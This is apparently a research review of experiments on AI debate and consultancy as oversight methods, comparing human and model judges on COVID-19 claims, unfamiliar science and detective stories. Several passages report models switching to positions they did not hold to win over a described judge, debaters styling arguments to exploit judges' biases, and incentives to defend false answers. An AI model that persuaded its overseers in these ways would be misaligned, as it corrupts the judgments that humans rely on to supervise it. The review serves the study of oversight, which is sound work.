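In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) looked for judges with firm opinions. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked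 against journal articles.

Each judge gave a first answer and then took part in either a debate or a consultancy. For three rounds, the judge read GPT-4o's arguments for assigned answers and asked questions. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false answer, but the judges couldn't read the sources themselves. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

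| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Most of that difference came from the mainstream judges. Among the sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

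Some of the difference may come from the judges rather than the method. The debates came after the consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges didn't know noticeably more at the start, but they already had practice and may have been better at weighing arguments.

The sceptics were also almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before they read anything. A judge's general distrust of masks doesn't determine whether they think cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. Sorting the judges by their first answer to each claim is therefore a more useful way to test whether debate corrects mistakes than sorting them by general outlook.

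### Judges who know little about the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers questions on which people have weaker opinions. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. For example, someone who believes that no supersonic aircraft has flown reliably will probably think that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight. In fact, it banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

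Participants first said which general view they held and which specific statement they thought was true. About half held the false general view. Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and said again which specific statement they thought was true. Each copy had an assigned statement to defend and no information about the participant's opinion.

Accuracy among the 92 judges in the main debate condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among 80 judges who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose by 16 points.

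The debate group happened to start well below chance, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups also read debates and gave new answers before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of ten points is probably a better estimate than sixteen. Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain because the consultancy group was so small.

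In another condition, the final question was about a different aspect of the same development. This tested whether a judge who had learned that supersonic airliners existed would apply that knowledge to a related question. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the result wasn't significantly better than guessing.

### Fixing mistakes and protecting correct answers

The published figures from both experiments are detailed enough to calculate how often judges changed their minds in each direction.

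| Questions and method | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

Debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy did in either experiment. It did better because fewer judges gave up correct answers. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can mislead a judge who started out right, whereas in a debate one side defends the judge's initial answer. A mistaken judge also hears their initial answer defended, which may be why debate didn't correct more of them.

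A consultant defending the correct answer was better than a debate at changing a mistaken judge's mind. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time after hearing such a consultant. But the consultant defended the wrong answer just as readily, and when it did, half of the judges who had started out right gave up their answer.

Confidence also made mistakes harder to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, 62% of mistaken judges with low confidence changed to the right answer, compared with 33% of those with high confidence.

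These rates imply that knowing the judge's opinion could reverse a debater's incentive. Without that knowledge, a debater should defend the true answer, which would win 70% of the COVID-19 debates and about 59% of the science debates. If it knew that the judge was mistaken, it would do better to defend the false answer, because the true one would win only 45% or 35% of the time. A consultant facing a mistaken judge might also do better with the false answer, which such judges accepted 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the true one, though that gap is small enough to be chance.

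The debaters in these two human experiments couldn't act on this, because they were assigned sides and didn't know what the judge thought. The models that Carro and colleagues let choose a side did know the judge's view.

### When a weaker model is the judge

Training a model through debate would take far more verdicts than people could give, so another model would probably do most of the judging. Rahman and colleagues got encouraging results with model judges. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates, about as often as human judges. When they gave it the background and COVID-19 opinions of a human participant, it was right 77.3% of the time. Telling both debaters the judge's background and opinions made little difference, with the judge right 78.5% of the time. Rahman and colleagues also tested 184 claims about climate change, using only model judges, and debate was again less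 risky than relying on a consultant who might be wrong.

The judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments* did worse. The researchers tested each model in its normal state and after instructing it to hold the false general view.

| Judge | Normal state | Instructed to hold the false view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 6% → 8% |
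| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 4% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 13% → 8% |

Among judges in their normal state, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Most of these models already knew the answers, so they had little room to improve. They may also have been too close in ability to the debaters for this to be a good test of oversight. Three small open models knew less, but all three became less accurate, with Gemma 3 4B falling from 72% to 48%.

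Much of this loss came from the order of the arguments, which affected Gemma's choice far more than correctness did. The researchers showed Gemma each debate in both orders, and it was right 68% of the time when the correct side came first but only 27% when the correct side came second.

With the false view, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected some of their mistakes, while GPT-5.2 abandoned most of its few correct answers. Even the best of the five models remained wrong about three-quarters of the time. It's unclear how much this reflects stubborn beliefs, because the model was told to answer from an assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that knows supersonic aircraft exist might stay wrong because it's following the instruction to answer from the assigned perspective.

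This may also explain why the two experiments got different results for models with assigned opinions. Rahman and colleagues gave their judges a biography and a list of general opinions, which left the model more room to use its own knowledge about a specific claim. In the later experiment, models given instructions gave the specific answer that matched their assigned opinion 87% of the time.

### Would several judges do better?

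A panel can cancel out individual mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another, a majority vote is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three judges err independently and each is correct with probability $p$, their majority vote is correct about 65% of the time when $p$ is 60%, but only about 35% when $p$ is 40%. Voting therefore improves accuracy only when each judge is right more than half the time, and it helps less when the judges share the same errors.

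*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* sorted human judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. Majority accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65%, the best result for people in the study. But when most members of a group had started with the false general view, the majority was right only 42% of the time after the debate.

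In one condition, judges discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading it. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their confidence rose by five points.

The model panels had three or seven members, some with the true general view and some with the false one. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped only in panels of seven made up of several models with different backgrounds, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%.

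In these discussions, wrong positions may also have been more persuasive than right ones. In panels of three Claude judges, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures for judges in the minority were 17% and 9%. The judges with the right answer gave in more often even though they had been more confident.

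If this held generally, it would contradict Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the evidence that it does is thin. The difference in panels of three wasn't statistically significant, and it was reversed in mixed panels, where judges in the minority were more likely to adopt the right answer than to abandon it. The researchers also point out that judges with the false view may have followed their instructions more closely. And these judges were persuading one another after a debate, whereas the claim is about two debaters addressing a judge. The tendency to side with the majority was much clearer. When the panel didn't have to agree, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority.

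### Arguments designed to exploit bias

A judge with no opinion about the question can still have habits that favour one side, such as trusting an argument more because it is longer or sounds more technical. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters can use such habits to win. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, they had one model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. Both debaters had to stick to the facts of the story, which the judges hadn't read.

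For each story, the team produced an ordinary debate and 16 altered versions. In each altered version, one side argued in a style aimed at one of four known biases, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. The altered side accused the culprit in half of the versions and the innocent suspect in the other half, so any shift in the verdicts would come from the style rather than from which side was right.

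In total, 369 people judged one debate each and received a small bonus if they identified the culprit. The altered style shifted verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

This estimate covers only altered debates that were selected for their effect. Liu and colleagues tried each one on six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Unselected manipulation would probably have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judge, so the selected debates may be closer to what training would produce. The experiment didn't test whether models learn such tactics without being told to use them.

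In the ordinary debates, judges identified the culprit in 37 of 72 cases, or 51%, so arguing for the correct side gave a debater almost no advantage. A shift of eight or nine points is larger than that advantage.

Judges who noticed the manipulation were no better at finding the culprit. About 30% of judges correctly said afterwards which side had argued in a biased way. They had chosen that side less often than the other judges (48% compared with 63%), but distrusting a biased side doesn't help when that side is right.

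Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but every version of a given story used the same order. The culprit's accuser went first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and judges did best on those two. These stories may have been easier, so the difference isn't good evidence that people share Gemma's preference for whoever speaks first.

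### Why the true side did better in some debates than others

The three experiments gave human judges quite different tasks.

| Questions | Judges | What the debaters could use | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 51 people with strong views, selected partly for careful reasoning | Web pages, true and false | 70% |
| Unfamiliar science | 324 non-specialists | The model's general knowledge | 59% |
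| Detective stories, ordinary debates | 72 members of the public | The facts of the story | 51% |

The COVID-19 judges had several advantages over people in the other two experiments, who read one fixed transcript. They could question the debaters, they judged about nine debates each, and they were right 63% of the time before the arguments began. The detective stories also had an unusually tempting wrong answer, because Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. The judges of these stories gave no opinion before the debate, but many would probably have picked the wrong person without any manipulation.

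What the debaters knew is harder to compare, because none of the three teams reports how often its debaters would have answered correctly on their own. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew most of the science, since weaker models got about 85% of it right without help. The GPT-4o debaters had sources supporting both answers to each COVID-19 claim. The model that planned the arguments about the detective stories had the solution, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why the true side did so poorly on them.

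The evidence the true side could show the judge seems to matter more. In the necklace story, the decisive clue was a set of heel marks in a carpet. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of the others focused on a guest's large coat pockets, which showed only that he could have hidden the necklace. The story of a missing briefcase gave judges little physical evidence to cite, and only 29% found the culprit.

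The contrast between people and models may have a similar explanation. Debate helped Khan and colleagues' model judges, who started near chance and learned facts from a story they couldn't see. The models judging the science debates mostly knew the relevant facts already, or had been told to believe the opposite, so the debaters had less to tell them that could change their answers.

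## Which answer do models defend when the choice is theirs?

In the debates about COVID-19, unfamiliar science and detective stories, the researchers decided which answer each model would defend. In a 2024 comparison of nine tasks, Kenton and colleagues also let models defend the answer they preferred, to find out whether training could amplify a model's existing mistakes. If a model is wrong and a weaker judge believes it, training on the judge's verdict would reward the mistake.

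### Sorting old debates by the model's own answer

For this analysis, the team reused its existing debates and consultancies, sorting them by the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly, with access to the article if there was one. Gemini had argued for both answers to each question in separate consultancies.

One of their questions is whether the cystic duct is the same as the bile duct. Suppose Gemini answers no. The team then counts the consultancy in which it argued for "no" as open consultancy and leaves out the one in which it argued for "yes". In the debate, the copy arguing for "no" becomes the protagonist and the other copy the antagonist. The debate itself stays the same, so judges are as accurate in open debate as in ordinary debate. The new labels only let the team separate the debates where Gemini's own answer was right from those where it was wrong.

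Some of Gemini's correct answers (88% on questions with a hidden article, 84% on closed questions and 71% on questions with images) were probably guesses, since every question had only two options. If Gemini either knew the answer or guessed, and was right on a share $s$ of questions, then it knew the answer on a share

$$k = 2s - 1$$

This gives 76% for hidden articles, 68% for closed questions and 42% for images. The calculation is too simple, because a model can be confidently wrong. But it shows why a preferred answer shouldn't automatically count as knowledge, especially on the questions with images.

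### An opponent helps most when the model is wrong

In open consultancy, Gemini was about equally convincing to judges whether its answer was right or wrong, so the judges were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. When Gemini had an opponent, judges were less likely to accept its answer in both cases, but the drop was much larger when the answer was wrong.

| Gemini's own answer | Judge accuracy in open consultancy | Judge accuracy in open debate |
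|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | Somewhat lower |
| Wrong | Low | Much higher than in consultancy, but lower than when Gemini was correct |

Kenton and colleagues present these accuracies in charts, so the numbers in the following example are invented to show the same pattern. Suppose a judge in open consultancy accepts 90% of a model's answers, right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, the judge would reach this many correct verdicts:

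| Questions the model gets right | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 82 | 77 |
| 80 | 74 | 74 |
| 60 | 58 | 68 |

When the model is right on 90 questions, the opponent causes the judge to reject nine more right answers and only four more wrong ones. When it is right on 60, the judge rejects six more right answers but 16 more wrong ones. In general, if an opponent lowers acceptance of right answers by $l$ and acceptance of wrong answers by $g$, it makes the judge more accurate when the model is right on less than a share

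$$\frac{g}{g+l}$$

of questions, which is 80% here.

The real results roughly fit this. Judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on the tasks with a hidden article, where Gemini was right most often. On the closed tasks and the questions with images, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, while weaker judges still did better in consultancy. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the arithmetic.

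For training, the correct-side advantage matters more than total accuracy. In the example, this advantage is zero in consultancy and 30 percentage points in debate, so only debate makes the model's reward depend on being right. This holds even when the model is right so often that debate produces fewer correct verdicts than consultancy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the judge's feedback is less likely to amplify wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy.

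### Why were Gemini's own mistakes so convincing?

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with ordinary consultancy, in which they assigned the consultant an answer. When the consultant defended the correct answer, judges were about equally accurate in both, which was nearly guaranteed because most of the conversations were the same. On closed tasks, for example, Gemini preferred the correct answer to 84% of the questions, so about 84% of the consultancies with an assigned correct answer also count as open consultancies.

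Judges believed wrong answers more often when Gemini chose them, in open consultancy, than when it was assigned them regardless of what it thought. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions Gemini gets wrong are harder than average, so judges are more likely to get them wrong too. Gemini may also argue better for a wrong answer when it believes it. The data can't separate these explanations, because the questions on which Gemini believed a wrong answer are the same ones that may be harder.

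Judges believed an open consultant's right and wrong choices about equally often, but the right choices were on questions Gemini could answer and the wrong ones were on questions it couldn't. The results therefore don't show that a consultant could do equally well with either answer to the same question. Ordinary consultancy allows that comparison, and there wrong answers seem to have been less convincing than correct ones. So on an average question, a consultant that knew the answer would probably have had some reason to defend it.

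### Would the judge do better just to trust the model?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 72 Denying the Future*, objected that we know Gemini 1.5 Pro isn't misaligned or deceptive, so we should expect a much weaker judge like Gemma to score worse if it does anything other than trust Gemini. One of the researchers replied that debate should in theory allow a judge to do better than it would by trusting the stronger model, even when nobody is trying to deceive the judge.

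A judge does better than simply trusting the model only if it rejects more wrong answers than right ones. When the model is right on 90 questions, the debate judge in the example rejects five wrong answers and 18 right ones, so it reaches 77 correct verdicts, compared with 90 from trusting the model. When the model is right on only 60, the judge rejects 20 wrong answers and 12 right ones, and reaches 68 correct verdicts instead of 60. A good model therefore leaves the judge few errors to correct and many right answers that it could wrongly reject.

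Michael anticipated a related problem in a comment under Roger's *Open consultancy*. Once a model becomes fairly trustworthy, judges may stop paying attention and defer to it too early. He suggested concentrating supervision on the cases where the model makes errors, which would bring its chance of being correct back towards 50%. In the example, an opponent is also most useful near 50%, though supervisors would need a way to recognise those cases in advance.

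A later experiment shows that a judge can do better than by accepting every solution. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write its own solutions to visual logic puzzles, with the slightly older Opus 4.5 as the judge. In open consultancy, the judge accepted every solution, so it was right as often as the solutions were, 60.8% of the time. Debate, with a critic that was free to agree, raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

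Debate helped in five of the eight pairings of models and subjects that Elasky and colleagues tested, mostly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions. It did this without making them reject more right ones, so it avoided the trade-off that Kenton and colleagues had found. But judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just approved the critic's opinion. Some of debate's advantage over trusting one strong model may therefore have come from judges trusting a second copy of that model.

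### The error in the first version

Kenton and colleagues released their paper on 5 July 2024 with an error in the results for open consultancy and open debate. Roger found it odd that, in the charts, weak judges on closed tasks were only about as accurate in open consultancy as when they answered alone, although they would have done better by always accepting Gemini's answer. Roger thought the judges might be too suspicious, which would be understandable because they had no way of knowing that the consultant was honest.

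The comment prompted the team to check their code. They had meant to sort the conversations by Gemini's direct answer, but the code used the judge model's direct answer. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, for instance, the supposed open consultant was Gemini arguing for whichever answer GPT-3.5 preferred.

This explains the pattern Roger saw. If GPT-3.5 would answer 70% of the questions correctly by itself, the consultant would argue for the correct answer 70% of the time, and a judge who always agreed would do no better than GPT-3.5 alone. Such a judge would be right on 84% of closed questions, based on Gemini's own answers.

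After the correction, weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to about that of Gemini answering directly, and above their accuracy in open debate. So the judges hadn't been too suspicious after all. The protagonist's win rate in open debate also rose slightly, but judge accuracy there didn't change, because relabelling a debater doesn't affect the verdict. The team published a revised version on 12 July.

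The figures and comparisons above come from the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, which includes the correction. Kenton and colleagues' preprint describes accuracy in open debate and open consultancy as roughly equal on the closed tasks and the questions with images. The NeurIPS version limits this to the strongest judge and adds that weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

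### Why this wasn't really a choice

The researchers treated Gemini's direct answer as its choice of side and never asked which side it would defend. Quanta Magazine described this as letting the models choose their own side, and the paper's abstract uses similar language. But Gemini wasn't choosing what to argue before a judge when it answered, so it had no incentive to pick the more persuasive option. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if models defended the answers they believed, but not whether they would defend them.

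Gemini's arguments might also have been different if it had chosen which answer to defend. The experimenters assigned it an answer before it wrote each argument, and its direct answer came from a separate conversation. A consultant that works through a problem and then picks a side can show the judge the reasoning that led to its answer, so a real open consultant might be more convincing, particularly on problems that take a long calculation.

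The judges couldn't have known when a consultant had been assigned the answer it preferred, because the team sorted the conversations afterwards. This happens to be close to what Roger recommended for training, which is that the judge assess each argument as if someone had assigned the side at random.

Roger and Kenton's team also wanted to learn different things from open consultancy. Roger meant it to reveal what a model believes. If Gemini always chose the answer it believed, users who trusted its choice would be right as often as Gemini, whatever the judge thought. Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant was mistaken, because it wasn't meant to catch a model's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues were more interested in the feedback a model would receive during training, which does depend on the judge. Roger agreed that their data came closer to showing this,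 though it still didn't capture what training would do.

The experiment Roger most wanted to see would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it choose its side. It might keep defending what it thinks is true, or learn to defend answers it thinks are wrong when those are easier to argue for. Even if it stayed honest, that could be luck. Roger therefore suggested an improved version that adds a small reward for bad behaviour. If the consultant knows the answer and earns an extra $\varepsilon$ for defending the false one, it does better with the truth only when

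$$p_T - p_F > \varepsilon$$

where $p_T$ and $p_F$ are again its chances of convincing the judge of a true and a false answer. A consultant that stayed honest despite a bonus worth five percentage points would show that the truth had a lead of more than five points, provided that training had given it a fair chance to discover the alternative.

A test that needs fewer resources would generate eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge finds most convincing. Roger considered this somewhat unrealistic because it treats the consultant as able to predict the judge perfectly. In the earlier noisy-judge example, the consultant stays honest because it can't do that. Picking the best of 16 arguments would instead reward whichever side happened to get lucky.

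### Letting both debaters choose

In open debate, the protagonist chooses an answer and the antagonist has to defend the other one, even if the antagonist agrees with the protagonist. Kenton and colleagues suggested a "fully open" version in which both debaters choose and may pick the same answer, as the 2018 proposal allowed. They thought this might make judges more accurate, but they didn't test it.

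Letting debaters choose their answers is appealing partly because the judge can't reject a right answer that both debaters give. How much this helps depends on how often the two debaters make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 84% of the time, the judge accepts any answer they agree on, and the judge settles 75% of disputes correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right answer about 71% of the time, disagree 27% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 3% of the time. The judge is then right on about 91% of questions, compared with 84% from accepting either debater's answer alone. If they always give the same answer, there are no disputes, and the judge is right 84% of the time.

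Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. The team mentioned that sampling the answers again or rewording the question might get the copies to disagree. This could draw the judge's attention to questions the model is unsure about, but it would do little about mistakes the model makes consistently. A debater forced to disagree would at least present the other side when the model makes those mistakes.

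Letting debaters choose their sides could also change which answer they have reason to defend. Suppose two equally skilled debaters know the correct answer, and each has a 50% chance of the reward if they agree. If the true side wins 70% of disputes, a debater who defends the truth has a 70% chance of the reward when its opponent defends the false answer and a 50% chance when its opponent also defends the truth. Defending the false answer would lower those chances to 50% and 30%, so it should defend the truth whatever its opponent does. If the false side wins 70% of disputes, the same reasoning leads both debaters to defend the false answer, and the judge never hears the case for the true one.

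The debaters also need a reason to engage with each other. Elasky and colleagues first had two debaters each propose an answer, but soon abandoned this format. They realised that if the judge scores each debater only on the quality of its final answer, neither gains anything by criticising the other's.

Roger doubted that open debate added much to ordinary debate and preferred two other combinations, both described in *Open consultancy*. In "distilled debate", a model predicts which side would win a debate, and users take the prediction as the answer without holding the debate. This averages out some of the judge's randomness and still takes rebuttals into account, but people can no longer follow how the decision was reached. The other combination is a debate between assigned sides in which the judge also sees the reasoning of a consultant that chose its own answer. This shows the judge what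 a model concluded when it was free to choose, along with the best case against it. Roger expected this to reduce the judge's randomness less than open consultancy does, and worried that debaters arguing about the consultant's reasoning would be less focused on the truth than in ordinary debate.

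## Do models defend what they believe or what the judge is likely to accept?

Carro and colleagues recorded what four models thought about a question, then described a judge who would probably disagree and asked each model which side it wanted to defend. Kenton and colleagues instead sorted their debates by Gemini's direct answers, which didn't require Gemini to decide what to argue in front of a judge.

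### Measuring what the models believed

Most of the 300 questions were short moral scenarios. In one, the model plays a scientist who realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction, and must decide whether to keep working on it. Another 50 questions were about matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The prompt required a clear position in at most 50 words and ruled out neutral answers.

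The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues treated each model's usual answer as its belief and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded.

They also measured how much each model's answers varied when they repeated a question six times, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

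where $p_i$ is the share of replies that took the first position, the second position or no clear position. It is zero if every reply is the same and about 1.1 if the replies are spread evenly. The four averages ranged from 0.011 to 0.021. GPT-4o's average of 0.012 is what a model would score if it gave one stray answer out of six on four of the 145 questions and never wavered on the rest.

The answers were very stable, but it's less clear that they reflected beliefs. Many of the scenarios have an obvious answer, like whether a judge should take a bribe or whether a personal trainer should invent certifications. A model trained to behave well would answer these consistently even if it had no real beliefs about them. Carro and colleagues describe their method of measuring belief as relatively weak.

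### Choosing a side for an unsympathetic judge

Carro and colleagues hand-wrote descriptions of the judge that conflicted with the model's answers. For example, when a model put duty above retribution, they described the judge as a vindictive person with a taste for vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win, and asked which position it would defend in front of this judge. For comparison, they asked the same question without describing the judge.

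All four models often abandoned their earlier answer when they saw the description, and rarely did so without it. Carro and colleagues show the rates in a chart and don't give percentages, but they do report how the models differed:

| Model | No description of the judge | Judge described as disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Rarely switched | Switched more in debate than in consultancy |
| GPT-4o | Rarely switched, slightly more in debate | Switched more in debate than in consultancy |
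| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rarely switched | Switched more in consultancy than in debate |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rarely switched | Switched more in consultancy than in debate |

The researchers had expected more switching in debate, where a model also has to beat an opponent. Only the two OpenAI models switched more in debate, so the results don't support a general rule about the two formats.

The effect of the description was significant in both formats (p < 0.0001). This figure comes from McNemar's test, which uses the number of questions $b$ on which a model switched only with the description and the number $c$ on which it switched only without it:

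$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The p-value makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but we can infer little from it about how common switching was. A model that never switched without a description could reach that level of significance by switching on just 16 of the 145 questions when given a description.

Carro and colleagues interpret the switches as sycophancy used to persuade. That seems a bit harsh, since the prompt told the models to win and the judge's character was the only new information they had. A competitive human debater with the same brief would probably do the same, and by the earlier calculation even a slight lean in the judge can make switching the better choice. Carro and colleagues argue that a switch needn't mean the belief was shallow, as some researchers would conclude, because their instructions made persuading the judge conflict with staying faithful to a belief.

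Every judge description in the experiment pointed away from the model's belief, so the results can't fully separate a model moving towards the judge's view from a model changing its answer because of the extra detail. Including a judge whose description was unrelated to the question would have helped. I expect the effect of extra detail to be small, though, because the answers changed little under rewording.

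### Would switching have won the debate?

The experiment measured which side models picked for a given judge, but it can't show whether that choice helped them win, because the judge described to them didn't judge the debates. The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model prompted to be analytical and objective. A model that switched sides to suit a vindictive judge therefore argued before one that had no instructions to be vindictive. Carro and colleagues did this deliberately, to keep the judge as open to persuasion as possible, and they list the effect of a model's choice on its win rate as an open question.

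Speaking order causes another problem. In the sequential debates, the model that had chosen its side spoke first in each round, and its opponent could read that argument before replying. With an unbiased judge, the second speaker should win about 145 of the 290 debates between each pair of models, give or take 17. In five of the six pairings, it won significantly more than that. The second speaker may benefit from having the last word, or this judge may favour whatever it read last. Either way, a model could choose the better side and still lose because it spoke first.

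### Why did models win more when they argued for what they believed?

Carro and colleagues also ran simultaneous debates, in which neither side saw the other's argument until the round was over. Every pair of models debated each question twice, swapping positions, and the judge read each debate in both orders. Each model then received one Elo rating for arguing in line with its belief and another for arguing against it.

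All four models had a higher rating when they argued for what they believed. The same was true in the sequential debates, although the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In those debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 did about equally well when defending their beliefs, but o3 did better overall because its performance dropped less when it argued against its own. Consultants also won more often with positions they believed, whether or not they had chosen the position themselves.

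Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the result may have another explanation, because in their data the judge kept picking the same position on most questions, no matter which model defended it. The last column of this table shows the agreement expected from a judge tossing a coin.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the more popular position | Coin tosses |
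|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own views played a substantial role. Those views probably overlapped with the debaters', since most chatbots would agree that a judge shouldn't take bribes. Suppose the debaters believed the position the judge favoured on 90% of questions, and the judge picked its favoured position 84.5% of the time. A debater defending its belief would then win

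$$0.9 \times 0.845 + 0.1 \times 0.155 \approx 78\%$$

of its debates, an advantage of more than 200 Elo points, even if it argued equally well for both positions. Having each model defend both positions makes the ranking of the models fair, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

The descriptions of the judge may have added to this effect. Debaters could still see them while writing, so a model arguing against its belief was often addressing someone it expected to agree. Arguments that appeal to a vigilante's values may not work on a neutral reader. In the sequential debates, models that switched sides also had to speak first, which would have made positions they didn't believe look even weaker.

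A separate comparison makes it harder to credit the wins to better arguments. Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the position that model believed and one against it, without labels showing which was which. GPT-5 more often chose the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It chose the argument for the model's belief as less aggressive in about 54% of pairs.

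Carro and colleagues call this paradoxical. They suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads to more elaborate stories, which may look like higher quality, but they aren't sure that this applies to AI. A simpler possibility is that unpopular positions need more explaining. If models wrote better arguments against their beliefs but still won more often when defending them, the judge's agreement with those beliefs seems a likelier reason for the wins than argument quality. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-5 rated individual arguments outside their debates, and clear arguments aren't always convincing.

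In the fairer test described earlier, two models that disagree defend the same position against the same opponent, so the judge's opinion of that position would also be the same for both.

### What if the question has a correct answer?

These results show that a model with a stable answer can still choose the other side when it has been told to win and can guess the judge's opinion, but they are weak evidence of what a model would do if it knew a fact and the judge believed otherwise. The judge's opinion was easy to guess here because the descriptions made it plain. Roger's hope that open consultancy would keep models honest depended on a harder kind of prediction, about which questions have a wrong answer that is easier to defend.

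A model could be more likely to defend its belief on a factual question than on a moral one. A debater who knows the answer may have evidence that would change the judge's mind, and such evidence is rarely available in a dispute over duty and revenge. Training for honesty might also make a model more reluctant to assert something false than to defend an unusual moral view. But a model that expects the judge to ignore its evidence would still have a reason to switch sides.

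Researchers could test this with factual questions that a model reliably answers correctly. They would tell the model that the judge believes the wrong answer, let it choose a side, and then use a judge who holds that belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* put a belief into the judge's instructions, but its debaters had assigned sides and didn't know what the judge believed.

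### Can models tell who will win?

Choosing the side most likely to win requires some ability to predict verdicts. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. Each model argued an assigned side in three speeches and, after each speech, placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen also ran three sets of debates between copies of the same model.

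| Debaters | Average bet after the first speech | Average bet after the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100% and average 50%. By the end of the debates between different models, the average was 33 points too high, regardless of which side deserved to win. In 61.7% of those debates, both sides put their chances above 75%. College debaters in an earlier study also overestimated their chances, by 15 points on average, but their estimates varied much more from one debate to the next.

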